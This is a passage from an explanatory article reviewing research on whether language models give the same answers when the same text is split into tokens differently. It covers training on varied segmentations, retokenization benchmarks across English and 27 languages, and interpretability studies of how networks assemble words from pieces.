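They also found an effect without changing any weights, by putting ten solved examples before each question for Llama 3.1 8B. Splitting the question heavily lowered accuracy by 11.5 points when the examples were tokenized canonically, but by only 5.7 when the examples were split too. A network's invariance to tokenization can thus depend on the rest of its context.

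*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* reports a less encouraging result. The experiment used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights as they are and trains a small set of additional ones, on 1,116 English science questions. The best scheme showed the model 30 copies of each question, with segmentations ranging from canonical to single characters. These are average accuracies on test questions in many languages:

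| Training | Canonical | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% |

Accuracy on random segmentations rose by 3.0 points, but training on canonical copies alone gave 1.9 of those. The relative drop from canonical to random segmentation was 8.5% before training and 8.6% after it. The model improved on every form of the questions, and the gap between forms stayed about the same. The same study describes this as improved robustness, which is fair if we measure accuracy on unusual input. But invariance, measured by the distance between outputs, hardly improved.

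Pretraining on varied segmentations has a clearer cost. Steger and colleagues compared two models of 50 million parameters, one trained on canonical text and one with StochasTok at a rate of 0.5. Each cell gives the canonically trained model first:

| Test | Canonical text | Split text |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 29.8 → 53.1 | 474.7 → 30.3 |
| ARC-Easy, science questions | 37.8% → 33.0% | 27.2% → 31.2% |
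| BLiMP, grammar | 84.8% → 83.0% | 69.0% → 80.4% |
| COPA, cause and effect | 66.0% → 61.0% | 49.0% → 59.0% |
| HellaSwag, everyday events | 31.6% → 29.6% | 27.4% → 30.6% |

In every test, the StochasTok model did worse on canonical text and better on split text. Sims and colleagues had found no loss on standard tests, but they split far fewer tokens.

### Training to read but not to write

Part of the cost on canonical text comes from asking the model to predict random choices. Suppose a string s has N(s) segmentations and training picks one uniformly. A perfect model then has to give each of them the probability p*(s)/N(s), and its loss on any one of them is

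$$-\log_2 p^*(s) + \log_2 N(s).$$

The second term measures only the randomness of the segmentation. For "Tokens", which has 52 segmentations under Llama 2, it is 5.7 bits. In the toy example, if 70% of texts are "ab" and training uses its two segmentations equally often, a perfect model gives [ab] and [a, b] a probability of 0.35 each. These still sum to 0.70, so the model's distribution over strings is as good as before. But most tests score only the canonical sequence, which makes the model look much worse. StochasTok doesn't sample segmentations uniformly, and its penalty is of the same kind but smaller.

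However, a model can learn to read varied segmentations without learning to write them. Steger and colleagues note that in fine-tuning we can vary the input and keep the answer canonical. If t is a random segmentation of the question and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ is the canonical answer, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid t, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

No term in the loss requires the model to predict t. Since the choice of t has nothing to do with the answer, the loss is smallest when the model gives the same answer distribution for every t that training can produce. A model that minimizes this loss is therefore invariant to these segmentations when it reads, and it doesn't have to assign probability to unusual ones when it writes.

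Provilkov and colleagues had found some support for this division in translation, where the model reads one text and writes another. With 16 million English–French sentence pairs, ordinary BPE scored 34.4. Varying the tokenization of only the source text raised the score to 34.8, while varying it on both sides lowered the score to 33.7. With 250,000 pairs, varying both sides worked best, so random target tokenization seems to hurt mainly when data are plentiful.

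Ordinary pretraining does not separate reading tokens from predicting them, because the model predicts each token and then reads it as context for the next one. To train the model only to read split tokens, developers would have to exclude its predictions of those tokens from the loss, and it would then learn less from each text.

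## Whether answers stay the same when only the segmentation changes

To measure how much segmentation affects the answers of models trained only on canonical segmentations, researchers *retokenize* a prompt. They replace its canonical segmentation with a different segmentation of the same text and run the model again.

### Twenty tests in English

Zheng and colleagues retokenized the questions of 20 standard tests covering school science, common sense, general knowledge, mathematics and reading. They used three instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further after pretraining to answer requests. For *random* segmentation, they broke each canonical token into smaller tokens, choosing uniformly among all the ways to do so. Their program did this by picking each piece with a probability proportional to the number of ways to segment the text after it. For *character-level* segmentation,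 they used only single characters.

They report how much of its canonical score each model kept, averaged over the tests:

| Model | Random | Character-level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These figures are high for input that almost never appeared in training. On easy science questions, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 90.8% when the text was split into single characters. OLMo's fell from 85.4% to 36.4% on the same questions, so the result varies widely between models of about the same size.

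Retention also overstates a model's robustness on multiple-choice tests, because guessing earns points. With character-level input, OLMo's score on a harder set of science questions fell from 77.0% to 32.4%, a retention of 42%. But guessing among four options gives 25%, and OLMo kept only 14% of its margin above that. On Winograd, which has two options per question, Qwen fell from 72.4% to 45.8%, a retention of 63% even though the new score is below the 50% expected from guessing.

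Finer segmentations generally lowered scores more. Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout, which skips merges at random, to produce segmentations of many lengths. The longer a segmentation was relative to the canonical one, the smaller the share of its score a model kept, on average. The researchers also tested Qwen on two Chinese tests, where splitting the text into single characters lowered its score by 3.6 points on exam questions and 2.0 on mathematics.

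*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread on four of the same tests. With character-level input, Gemma 2 9B lost 3.5 to 7.8 points and Qwen2.5 7B lost 2.3 to 9.1, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost 30.8 to 35.8.

### Equal scores and equal outputs

Invariance requires the answer to each text to stay the same, so comparing average accuracy can't establish it. On the harder science questions, Qwen scored 86.4% with canonical input and 84.6% with random segmentation, so at least 1.8% of its answers changed between right and wrong. The share could be as high as 29% if the 13.6% of questions it got wrong with canonical input were entirely different from the 15.4% it got wrong with random segmentation. The scores also don't show whether it changed from one wrong answer to another.

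The output can change even when the answer does not, as in the toy model. *Mind the Gap* (2025) documents a real case. Many multiple-choice tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the option letters. The space before the letter can be part of the letter's token, as in the encoder's own tokenization, or a separate token before it. Test programs differ on this, and the people who run them had mostly treated the choice as unimportant.

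For Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the choice hardly affected accuracy, which was 71.2% with the separate space and 71.3% with the joined one. But the model's probabilities changed enough that the *expected calibration error* fell from 2.2 to 0.9 points. This measure groups answers by the probability the model gave them and averages the gap between that probability and the share of answers that were right.

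Other models' scores moved too. Joining the space to the letter raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B by more than 11% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday events. On MMLU, it changed which model came first:

| Model | Separate space | Joined space |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |

For longer replies, Zheng and colleagues had another language model act as a judge, comparing each reply to a retokenized request with the reply to the canonical version. A score of 50 means the judge had no overall preference. Qwen scored 48.2 with character-level requests. An invariant network would score 50, but so would one that wrote completely different replies of equal quality.

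### Tasks that improve

Zheng and colleagues also looked for tasks on which the canonical segmentation might be a handicap. They gave Llama 3.1 8B single characters for three tasks that depend on spelling or exact symbols, and regrouped the digits for arithmetic:

| Task | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words whose initials spell an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
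| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 8492079913 into [849, 207, 991, 3]. Grouping from the right gives [8, 492, 079, 913], where a person would put the commas, so every group stands for units, thousands, millions or billions, whatever the number's length. With the canonical grouping, the value of a group depends on how many digits follow it.

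A gain of 33.7 points violates invariance as much as an equal loss would. It is also a problem for the view that only the canonical segmentation counts. That view puts Llama's accuracy on these sums at 36.5% and excludes the 70.2% because it came from non-canonical inputs. But the text and the weights are the same in both cases, and the network can evidently do this arithmetic much better than it does with its usual input.

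### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The models in the 20 tests were all instruction-tuned. *Base models*, which have only been through pretraining, behave very differently. Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 requests segmented into single characters, with the labels "Question" and "Answer", and measured the share of words in each reply that were among the 10,000 most common in English. Neither model scored above 0.32 on this measure. Their replies were full of forms such as "haviin" and "hoome". Some were still recognisably about the request. For example, one reply to a person who liked to host guests began with a garbled expression of pleasure at hearing about it.

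Most of the improvement came with *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage at which developers train the model on example requests and answers. These examples are tokenized canonically, so the improvement did not come from training on non-canonical segmentations. To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 1B several times, changing one thing each time.

Ordinary fine-tuning gave a spelling score of 0.786 on character-level requests. Developers normally compute the loss only on the answer, but including the request made no important difference. Replacing the special chat markers with the plain words "Question" and "Answer" didn't either. Removing all labels and running the request and answer together lowered the score to 0.070. Another version, which scored 0.181, kept the chat markers but replaced each request with the first part of its answer, leaving the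 rest as the answer.

So the model needs examples in which the prompt and the reply are different kinds of text, with a marked boundary between them. One explanation consistent with this is that a base model continues a text in the same style, and it processes a prompt split into single characters like a text full of mistakes. Fine-tuning would then teach the model to reply fluently whatever the request looks like.

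If that's right, base models should understand retokenized text quite well, and an experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that OLMo 2 7B does. They showed it a Wikipedia passage in a random segmentation, then the same passage in canonical form, with a note that the two texts were identical. The average loss on the canonical copy was about 2.5 nats per token without the retokenized copy and about 0.06 nats with it, which correspond to typical probabilities of 8% and 94% for the right token. In checkpoints from pretraining, the loss with the retokenized copy kept falling after the loss without it had levelled off, so the model was already learning to read such text before any fine-tuning.

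However, a skill that a model learns on canonical text may not fully carry over to other segmentations. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on canonically tokenized questions about letters, and it was much less accurate when they retokenized the questions at random.

### Odd segmentation and bad spelling

Zheng and colleagues tested their explanation with 500 common English words. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to repeat a word presented in single characters, correcting any typos. In the other, it had to pick the misspelled word from a pair. One word was spelled correctly but split into characters, such as "farmer", and the other was misspelled but canonically encoded, such as "farme". Each prompt included solved examples.

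| Task | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the word | 90.8% | 92.0% |
| Find the misspelling | 48.2% | 55.8% |

Both models nearly always recovered the word. Both did badly on the misspelling task, where guessing gives 50%. Zheng and colleagues call this chance performance, which is slightly too strong for the instruction-tuned model, since guessing on 500 words would give a score as far from 50% as that model's only about once in a hundred tries. They give no score for the same task with both words canonically encoded, so some of the difficulty may lie in the task itself.

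The network is close to invariant when the task is to identify which word a sequence spells, but not when the task is to judge whether the word is spelled correctly. It rates "farmer" in single characters about as likely to contain a mistake as a word that is actually misspelled. Kaushal and Mahowald's argument about typos made this outcome plausible. A function that maps "farme" and an oddly segmented "farmer" to the same thing is a function of the intended word. It ignores the missing letter in "farme" but responds to segmentation, which doesn't change the text.

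### Twenty-seven languages

English is a favourable case. It makes up much of the training data, its tokens are long, and spaces separate its words. Ghosh and Jyothi, in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the comparison in 27 languages with six tests. They retokenized the whole prompt, including the instructions and the answer options, and averaged over five random draws. The table gives each model's average canonical score and the share of it that the model lost:

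| Model | Canonical score | Loss, random | Loss, character-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Zheng and colleagues tested the same version of Llama in English and found losses of 12.3% and 20.6%, about half as large. But the two studies also used different tests and different segmentations. Zheng and colleagues only split canonical tokens into smaller ones, while Ghosh and Jyothi drew from all segmentations, including those with tokens that cross canonical boundaries. Within Ghosh and Jyothi's study, though, English was among the most stable languages, and Basque, Dutch and Hungarian had larger losses as the cuts became finer.

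Ghosh and Jyothi connect these differences to *fragmentation*, the average number of tokens the encoder uses per word. Languages with few tokens in the vocabulary have more fragmented text and tended to lose more accuracy. The same pattern held for individual questions. Among English science questions with the same result under canonical tokenization, one extra token per word cut the odds of a correct answer under random segmentation by about two thirds. The reduction was almost as large in Chinese, but only about 13% in Basque and Italian. They acknowledge that they can't separate fragmentation from other influences, such as how much of each language was in the training data.

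The relationship also cannot hold when fragmentation is extreme. If nearly every text had only one segmentation, any network would be almost invariant, whatever it had learned. Qwen3's tokenizer already splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 segmentations, compared with about $10^{60}$ under Gemma's tokenizer. On science questions in Gujarati, random segmentation lowered Qwen's score by 1.7 points and Gemma's by 4.2. Ghosh and Jyothi left such languages out of their main results for this reason.

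Non-canonical prompts are usually longer, and length alone might lower accuracy, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science test using only segmentations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy still fell in 23 of 24 languages, by 2.8 points on average. It fell by 7.8 points in Hungarian, 1.5 in German and 0.1 in English, and rose slightly in French. They conclude that the position of the token boundaries matters in itself. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show how much of the loss on unrestricted segmentations is due to length, because a segmentation close to the canonical length usually changes fewer tokens as well.

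### Short answers and multiple choice

The two studies disagree about which kind of question suffers more. These are the average losses under random segmentation, with the figures for the 27 languages calculated from the results for each test:

| Study | Model | Short answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 14.4% |
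| | OLMo 2 7B | 24.6% | 28.8% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama 3.1 8B | 26.0% | 22.7% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

Zheng and colleagues suggest why writing a short answer might be easier than choosing an option. The model writes its reply in canonical tokens, so after a few words it has familiar input to continue from, whereas a model that must name an option at once has only the retokenized question. This explanation is plausible, but if it were right, both studies should show the same pattern.

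Guessing probably explains much of the disagreement. All four multiple-choice tests in the multilingual study have four options, so a model that guessed at random would score about 25%. Llama's average on the science questions fell from 72.2% to roughly 54.7%, a loss of 24% of its score but 37% of its margin above guessing. Measured against that margin, the losses across all four tests are roughly 36% for Llama and 14% for both Qwen and Gemma. Llama and Gemma then seem to lose more on multiple choice than on short answers, as in the English study, while Qwen seems to lose slightly less. The correction is rough because a model that fails to name an option on some questions can score below 25%.

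The results also depend on which tests are used. Ghosh and Jyothi used only two short-answer tests, one on mathematics and one on finding a phrase in a passage, while Zheng and colleagues used nine. In the English study, performance fell more on mathematical word problems than on most other short-answer tests. Two tests are too few to show that short answers are more sensitive in general.

### Many segmentations of the same problem

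An average over one segmentation per question doesn't reveal how much the output varies for a single text. Jain and colleagues measured this more directly. For each problem, they ran OLMo 2 7B on the canonical prompt and on 150 random segmentations, with between 20% and 100% of the tokens open to re-segmentation. The model always took its most probable token, so all variation came from the input. If c of n segmentations lead to a correct solution, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen segmentations does so is

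$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 successes among 10 segmentations, for example, at least one of 3 tries succeeds 53% of the time. A network exactly invariant to segmentation would give the same solution every time, so c would be either 0 or n for each problem, and extra tries would never help.

Retokenized prompts helped on Python programming and on two versions of a school mathematics test, where the share of problems solved rose steadily with k. Some programming problems were solved only with retokenized prompts. For most of the programming tasks, the programs varied more in structure between segmentations than between ordinary random samples from the canonical prompt, although this comparison includes programs that didn't work.

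In a follow-up on five programming problems, Jain and colleagues tried 256 random segmentations per problem, of which only 13, 4, 1, 1 and 1 led to a working program. They then started from each successful segmentation, applied one BPE merge at a time, and kept the merge if the new program still passed its tests. This produced 459 more successful segmentations for three of the problems and none for the other two. No sequence of merges reached the canonical segmentation. In some cases, then, similar segmentations also seem to work, while in others success may depend on one exact segmentation of the prompt.

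Jain and colleagues compared retokenizing with two other ways of getting varied answers. One was *temperature sampling*, which keeps the prompt's canonical tokenization and draws output tokens at random according to their probabilities. The other was adding typos to the prompt by doubling letters or replacing them with neighbouring keys. For any number of tries, temperature sampling solved the most programming problems, followed by typos and then retokenizing. Retokenizing also used the most prompt tokens per try.

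The order of the last two is surprising, because a network that responded only to the text should do better on a retokenized prompt, which leaves the text unchanged, than on one with typos. Jain and colleagues suggest that typos help because they change more about the prompt, which leads to more varied attempts. But single attempts also failed less often with typos, so the difference may be partly because typos do less harm. Training data contain many canonically tokenized typos and hardly any non-canonical segmentations. The comparison isn't exact, though, because a typo changes one letter in a token, while retokenizing can break the same token into many pieces.

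*Improving Self Consistency in LLMs through Probabilistic Tokenization* (2024), an earlier study, found retokenizing more useful. Sampling several segmentations of a prompt gave better results on reasoning tasks than temperature sampling did. The study used self-consistency, which takes the most common final answer among several attempts, whereas Jain and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The results can both be right, since agreement on the correct answer helps in a vote, but variety among attempts helps when only one has to succeed.

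### Larger and newer models

Within a model family, larger models lose somewhat less. Ghosh and Jyothi compared three sizes of Qwen3 on random segmentations:

| Test | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21.1% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Finding a phrase in a passage | 14.6% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Exam questions | – | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| Science questions | – | 8.5% | 7.2% |

The 4B model often failed to use the required answer format on the last two tests, so its figures there are meaningless. In mathematics, the three models had almost the same canonical scores, so the 14B model's smaller drop in score doesn't simply reflect greater skill at the task.

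Researchers disagree about whether robustness is part of general competence. Jain and colleagues think it is, because it rose along with canonical performance during training. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that their better models kept more of their scores. Ghosh and Jyothi consider robustness a distinct property, and their results support them. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have almost the same average canonical score, yet Llama lost twice as much when the segmentation changed. Jain and colleagues' own comparison of model families also fits Ghosh and Jyothi's view better. Qwen3 8B solved almost as many programming problems with retokenizing as with temperature sampling, while the gap was much larger for Gemma 3 27B. Competence seems to help, but something else about how developers build and train a model also matters a good deal.

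Increasing a model's size improves its ability to read unusual segmentations more than its ability to continue them. Xu and colleagues found that larger models did no better when a prompt ended inside a token. Typical errors were an extra space, a skipped character or a different word with the same meaning. The substituted words suggest that the model predicted the right meaning but favored other tokens over the one that would have spelled the expected word.

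The largest models tested are the 70B and 72B models in *Mind the Gap*, and that study varied only a single space. All the tests used open-weight models. Companies that offer proprietary models generally accept text and encode it on their own servers, so outside researchers can't choose the segmentation the model receives.

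## How the network processes an unfamiliar segmentation

Some models answer almost as well from single characters as from their usual tokens. A network could do this in two ways. It might work out the text from whatever tokens it receives and compute its answer from that. Or it might convert the unfamiliar tokens back into the units it learned in training, then run its usual computation on those. Both would produce similar accuracy, so researchers have looked inside the network to find out which one happens.

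Nearly all these models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, called the *hidden state*, and every layer updates it in two steps. *Attention* brings in information from earlier positions, and then a *feed-forward network* processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector, and the running total is called the *residual stream*.

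### Assembling words from pieces

Even in ordinary text, a model often has to combine several tokens to interpret a word. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into [n, ort, he, astern], and none of these pieces reveals much about the word's meaning. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea that early layers join such pieces into a single representation, a process called *detokenization*. Early evidence included a set of neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". Training on canonically tokenized text encourages models to learn detokenization, which could help explain how they process other segmentations.

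Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the process works on splits that the tokenizer would never make. They took single-token words, such as "cats", and cut them at random into two to five pieces. They gave the pieces to Llama 2 7B after the 100 tokens that preceded the word in the original text. At each layer, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. The whole word's vector was the closest in more than 80% of cases at layer 15, and 93.2% of the words had at least one layer where it was the closest.

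Words that normally take several tokens have no input vector of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state from the word's last piece, inserted it into a new prompt where a word would go, and asked the model to repeat the original word. The model repeated 64% of the words correctly when the hidden states came from the best layers, around layers 5 to 7, although it had never received such vectors as input. They conclude that the network has an *inner lexicon*, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. But for 22.6% of the words, the model failed with hidden states from every layer.

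To find where the words come from, they looked for feed-forward updates that pointed towards the whole word and deleted them. With words such as "eating", split into [eat, ing], this reduced retrieval from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates had almost no effect. That result is a little circular, since they removed the updates that resembled the word and then checked whether the hidden state still resembled it. A second test avoids the problem by asking for the capital of a country whose name they had split in two:

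| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name in one token | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random updates deleted | 74% |
| Split, updates for the country's name deleted | 41% |

The targeted deletion lowered the score by 47 points and random deletion lowered it by 14, so about 30% of the drop from targeted deletion might have come from deleting any updates at all.

The network seems to discard some information about a word's pieces after assembling them. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained simple classifiers to identify the current and preceding tokens from a hidden state. In the early layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a multi-token word or name, which did not happen at other tokens. If later layers can't access how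 a word was split, their output can't depend on it. However, the classifiers could only detect information stored in a linear form, and later layers can still attend to the positions of the earlier pieces.

### Word recovery from single characters

Yang and colleagues applied similar methods to whole questions split into single characters, to find out whether the canonical tokens reappear inside the network. They call this reappearance *word recovery*.

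Let $h_j$ be the hidden state at character j in some layer, and let $W_{\text{embed}}$ be the table of input vectors, with one row for each vocabulary token. They compute

$$p_j = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{\text{embed}}\, h_j),$$

which gives the highest values to the tokens whose input vectors best match the hidden state. They keep the top five tokens at each character and pool them over the whole question. If T is the set of canonical tokens in the question and P is the pooled set, the recovery score for that layer is

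$$R = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T|}.$$

Suppose the question is "What is natural gas?", with five canonical tokens including the question mark. If four of them appear in the pool, the score is 0.8.

The following results are for the science questions in ARC-Easy. The recovery score is the highest that each model reached in any layer:

| Model | Recovery score | Canonical accuracy | Change with single characters |
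|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | −3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | −35.8 |

All three models recover a substantial share of the tokens. Llama recovers more than Qwen yet loses about fifteen times as much accuracy, so the recovery score doesn't predict robustness across model families.

Yang and colleagues put more weight on when recovery happens. Gemma recovers most tokens in its early layers, while Llama recovers only about a quarter there and most of the rest much later, perhaps too late to be useful. Within a family, models with stronger early recovery lost less accuracy. Qwen's accuracy fell by 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. But larger models could also be more robust for other reasons. Mistral 7B recovers tokens much like Qwen 7B throughout the network, yet its accuracy fell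 from 83.5% to 25.1%, about what guessing among four options would give. Yang and colleagues say they can't explain the differences between families.

The score has some weaknesses. A token counts as recovered if it appears among the top five at any character, even in a different word, and a question of 60 characters allows up to 300 guesses per layer. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis, counting a token only if it appeared at one of its own characters. Scores fell slightly, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. It would also be useful to check how often the method "recovers" plausible words that aren't in the question.

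The score can also be too low, because a network might represent a word in a form that doesn't resemble the word's input vector. Qwen recovers only 39% of tokens with five or more characters, but loses almost no accuracy on ARC-Easy. Either the method misses many words that Qwen has assembled, or Qwen can answer without assembling words into canonical tokens.

### Removing words and blocking attention

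To test whether the network uses the recovered words, Yang and colleagues tried to remove them. For a canonical token with output vector w, they changed the hidden state at each of its characters to

$$h - \langle h, w \rangle\, w,$$

where $\langle h, w \rangle$ is the dot product, a measure of how far h points along w. They did this from a chosen layer through to the last. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers where words first become recoverable, and hardly changed when they started late. They take this as evidence that the network needs the recovered words early on and has finished using them by the later layers.

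The timing is weaker evidence than it appears. An intervention that starts at layer 3 also covers every later layer, so it changes many more layers than one that starts at layer 25. Almost any damaging change would produce the same pattern. Changing one layer at a time, or a fixed number of layers, would better test when the words matter.

Yang and colleagues detected words with input vectors but removed them with output vectors. These vectors are the same in Gemma but separate in Qwen 7B, so the Qwen experiment may not remove what was detected using the recovery score. The formula also removes exactly the component along w only if w has length 1. If w had length 2, the component would reverse direction and become three times as large. Yang and colleagues report no comparison with random directions of the same length, so it's unclear how much damage comes from losing the word and how much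 from disturbing the hidden state.

Another experiment blocked attention between the characters of each canonical token. In "gas", for example, the position of "s" could not attend to "g" or "a", but it could still attend to other words. Accuracy fell most when the blocking began in early layers. Blocking this attention in only the first five layers also reduced the recovery score throughout the network, which supports the idea that early attention helps assemble words.

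The experiment again lacks a matched control, such as blocking the same number of connections between characters of different words. But one example suggests that the damage is specific. When a model read "What is the capital of France?" in single characters, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. With attention blocked only within "France", this fell to 0.18, and Rome, Berlin and Madrid were among the next most likely answers. The model still treated the question as one about a capital, but had mostly lost the information about which country was meant.

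These experiments make it likely that networks assemble words from characters and that doing so helps. They don't show that the assembled units have to be canonical tokens, or that a network must assemble words in order to answer.

### When assembly fails

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment, comparing splits that the network assembles well with splits that it doesn't. They took 8,933 words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B and split each in two. Two layers before the end of the network, they measured success by the *cosine similarity* between the hidden state at the last piece and the hidden state for the unsplit word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

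Among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the most probable next token was the same as for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth. For example, [ad, vanced] led to much the same predictions as "advanced". But after [advance, d], the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Likewise, after [media, n], it predicted "ation", as in "nation".

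To find the cause, Busigin and Pinter paired splits that the network assembles well with splits that share a piece but are assembled badly. For example, the network assembles [po, or] well, with a similarity of 0.91, but [err, or] badly, with a similarity of 0.48. Since the last piece is the same, the difference must come from what attention brings in from the first. They copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, in the second layer only. Across 6,409 such pairs, this moved the final hidden states 53% of the way towards the state for the word whose attention output was copied.

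Copying also changed the predictions. Without it, the most probable next token matched the one for the other word, unsplit, 3.5% of the time. With copying, it matched 27.6% of the time, which closes 42% of the gap to the 60.4% match rate of the good splits themselves. Copying from an unrelated word closed only 1% of the gap, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the network.

For pairs that share the first piece, such as [fo, lder] and [fo, od], copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap in hidden states, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention first carries information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network then combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models. In Llama 2, a word split into six pieces needed more layers than a word split into two, but still only about a fifth of the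 network.

By the third layer, a simple measurement of the hidden state ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time. But Busigin and Pinter note that the hidden state after a failed split could differ from the canonical one and still support sensible answers. They tested only single-token words, because other words have no unsplit version for comparison.

### Distance from the canonical state

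The measurements of OLMo 2 7B by Jain and colleagues also bear on whether networks repair their input. For re-segmented prompts, the average shift in the hidden state shrank during pretraining in most layers but grew in the last. If $h^0$ is the state for the canonical prompt and $h^\mu$ the state for another segmentation μ, the displacement is

$$x^\mu = h^\mu - h^0.$$

The reported length of the average displacement measures the shift that unusual segmentations have in common, while the reported variance measures how much individual displacements differ from that average. If one segmentation moved the state by (3, 0) and another by (−3, 0), the average would be zero but the variance would be large. A shared shift might reflect the segmentations' unfamiliarity, or just the greater length of the prompt.

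The variance also shrank considerably during pretraining without disappearing. Rescaling in the last layer may explain why the average grew there, since it can turn a shrinking distance into a growing one. Suppose the hidden states have length 100 and lie 10 apart early in training, then have length 20 and lie 4 apart later. The absolute distance falls by more than half, but the distance relative to length doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. The last layer also multiplies each component by a learned factor, which could increase the distance further.

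The growth still matters because the network calculates its next-token probabilities from the rescaled vector. Earlier layers can bring the states closer in absolute terms without making the outputs more alike. Cosine similarity or a direct comparison of next-token probabilities would show whether that happened here.

We would expect the network's hidden states to approach the canonical ones whether it was repairing its input or had learned to compute a function of the text.

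### Canonical units or text

These explanations are hard to separate because perfect repair would have the same effect on outputs as perfect invariance. Perfect repair means that the network treats any sequence t like the canonical sequence for the same text:

$$F(t) = F(\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(t))) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

If the equation holds, F is segmentation-invariant, because the right-hand side is the same for any two sequences that spell the same string. Conversely, if F is segmentation-invariant, the equation holds, because t and enc(dec(t)) always spell the same string.

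The evidence for word assembly fits two views. If the network has learned a function of the text, assembly is how it computes that function. On the canonical view, the function is still the one defined on canonical input, and the early layers correct other input before the later layers process it. A defender of the token view can accept either description of how F produces its values and still point to [advance, d] as a case where those values differ between segmentations of the same string. The experiments give the summation view little support, because each follows one segmentation through the network and none finds the network adding up several.

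Evidence from typos supports the error-correcting description. Kaplan and colleagues also swapped, deleted or inserted a letter in single-token words, and the hidden state matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) identified neurons and attention heads that are especially active on typos and seem to help correct them, though these also help with understanding context in general. A process that turns "farme" into "farmer" doesn't preserve the text, which is consistent with the difficulty models had in telling a misspelled word from an oddly segmented one.

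There is also evidence that networks do the reverse and recover letters from canonical tokens. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) trained classifiers on four models to identify a token's letters from its hidden state. The classifiers were fairly accurate in early layers, less accurate in middle layers, and almost perfect in later layers. So spelling information becomes available again after the network has processed the word, and the network could use it to compute a function of the text. But the classifiers' success doesn't show that the network uses this information for anything other than spelling.

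The two descriptions make different predictions when the canonical token is faulty. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies *glitch tokens*, vocabulary entries that a model can't reliably repeat, spell or count the letters of. In one example, a model describes a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", a single token, but correctly describes an icon library when asked about "fort awesome". If the network converted every segmentation into the canonical token, splitting a glitch token should produce the same failure.

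It often doesn't. Without changing the models, Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens with shorter tokens that spell the same string, and counted a token as repaired if the model then passed all three tests:

| Replacement | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the last merge | 38.4% | 41.9% | 43.5% |
| Single characters or bytes | 47.6% | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Best split found by searching | 85.0% | 87.5% | 89.0% |

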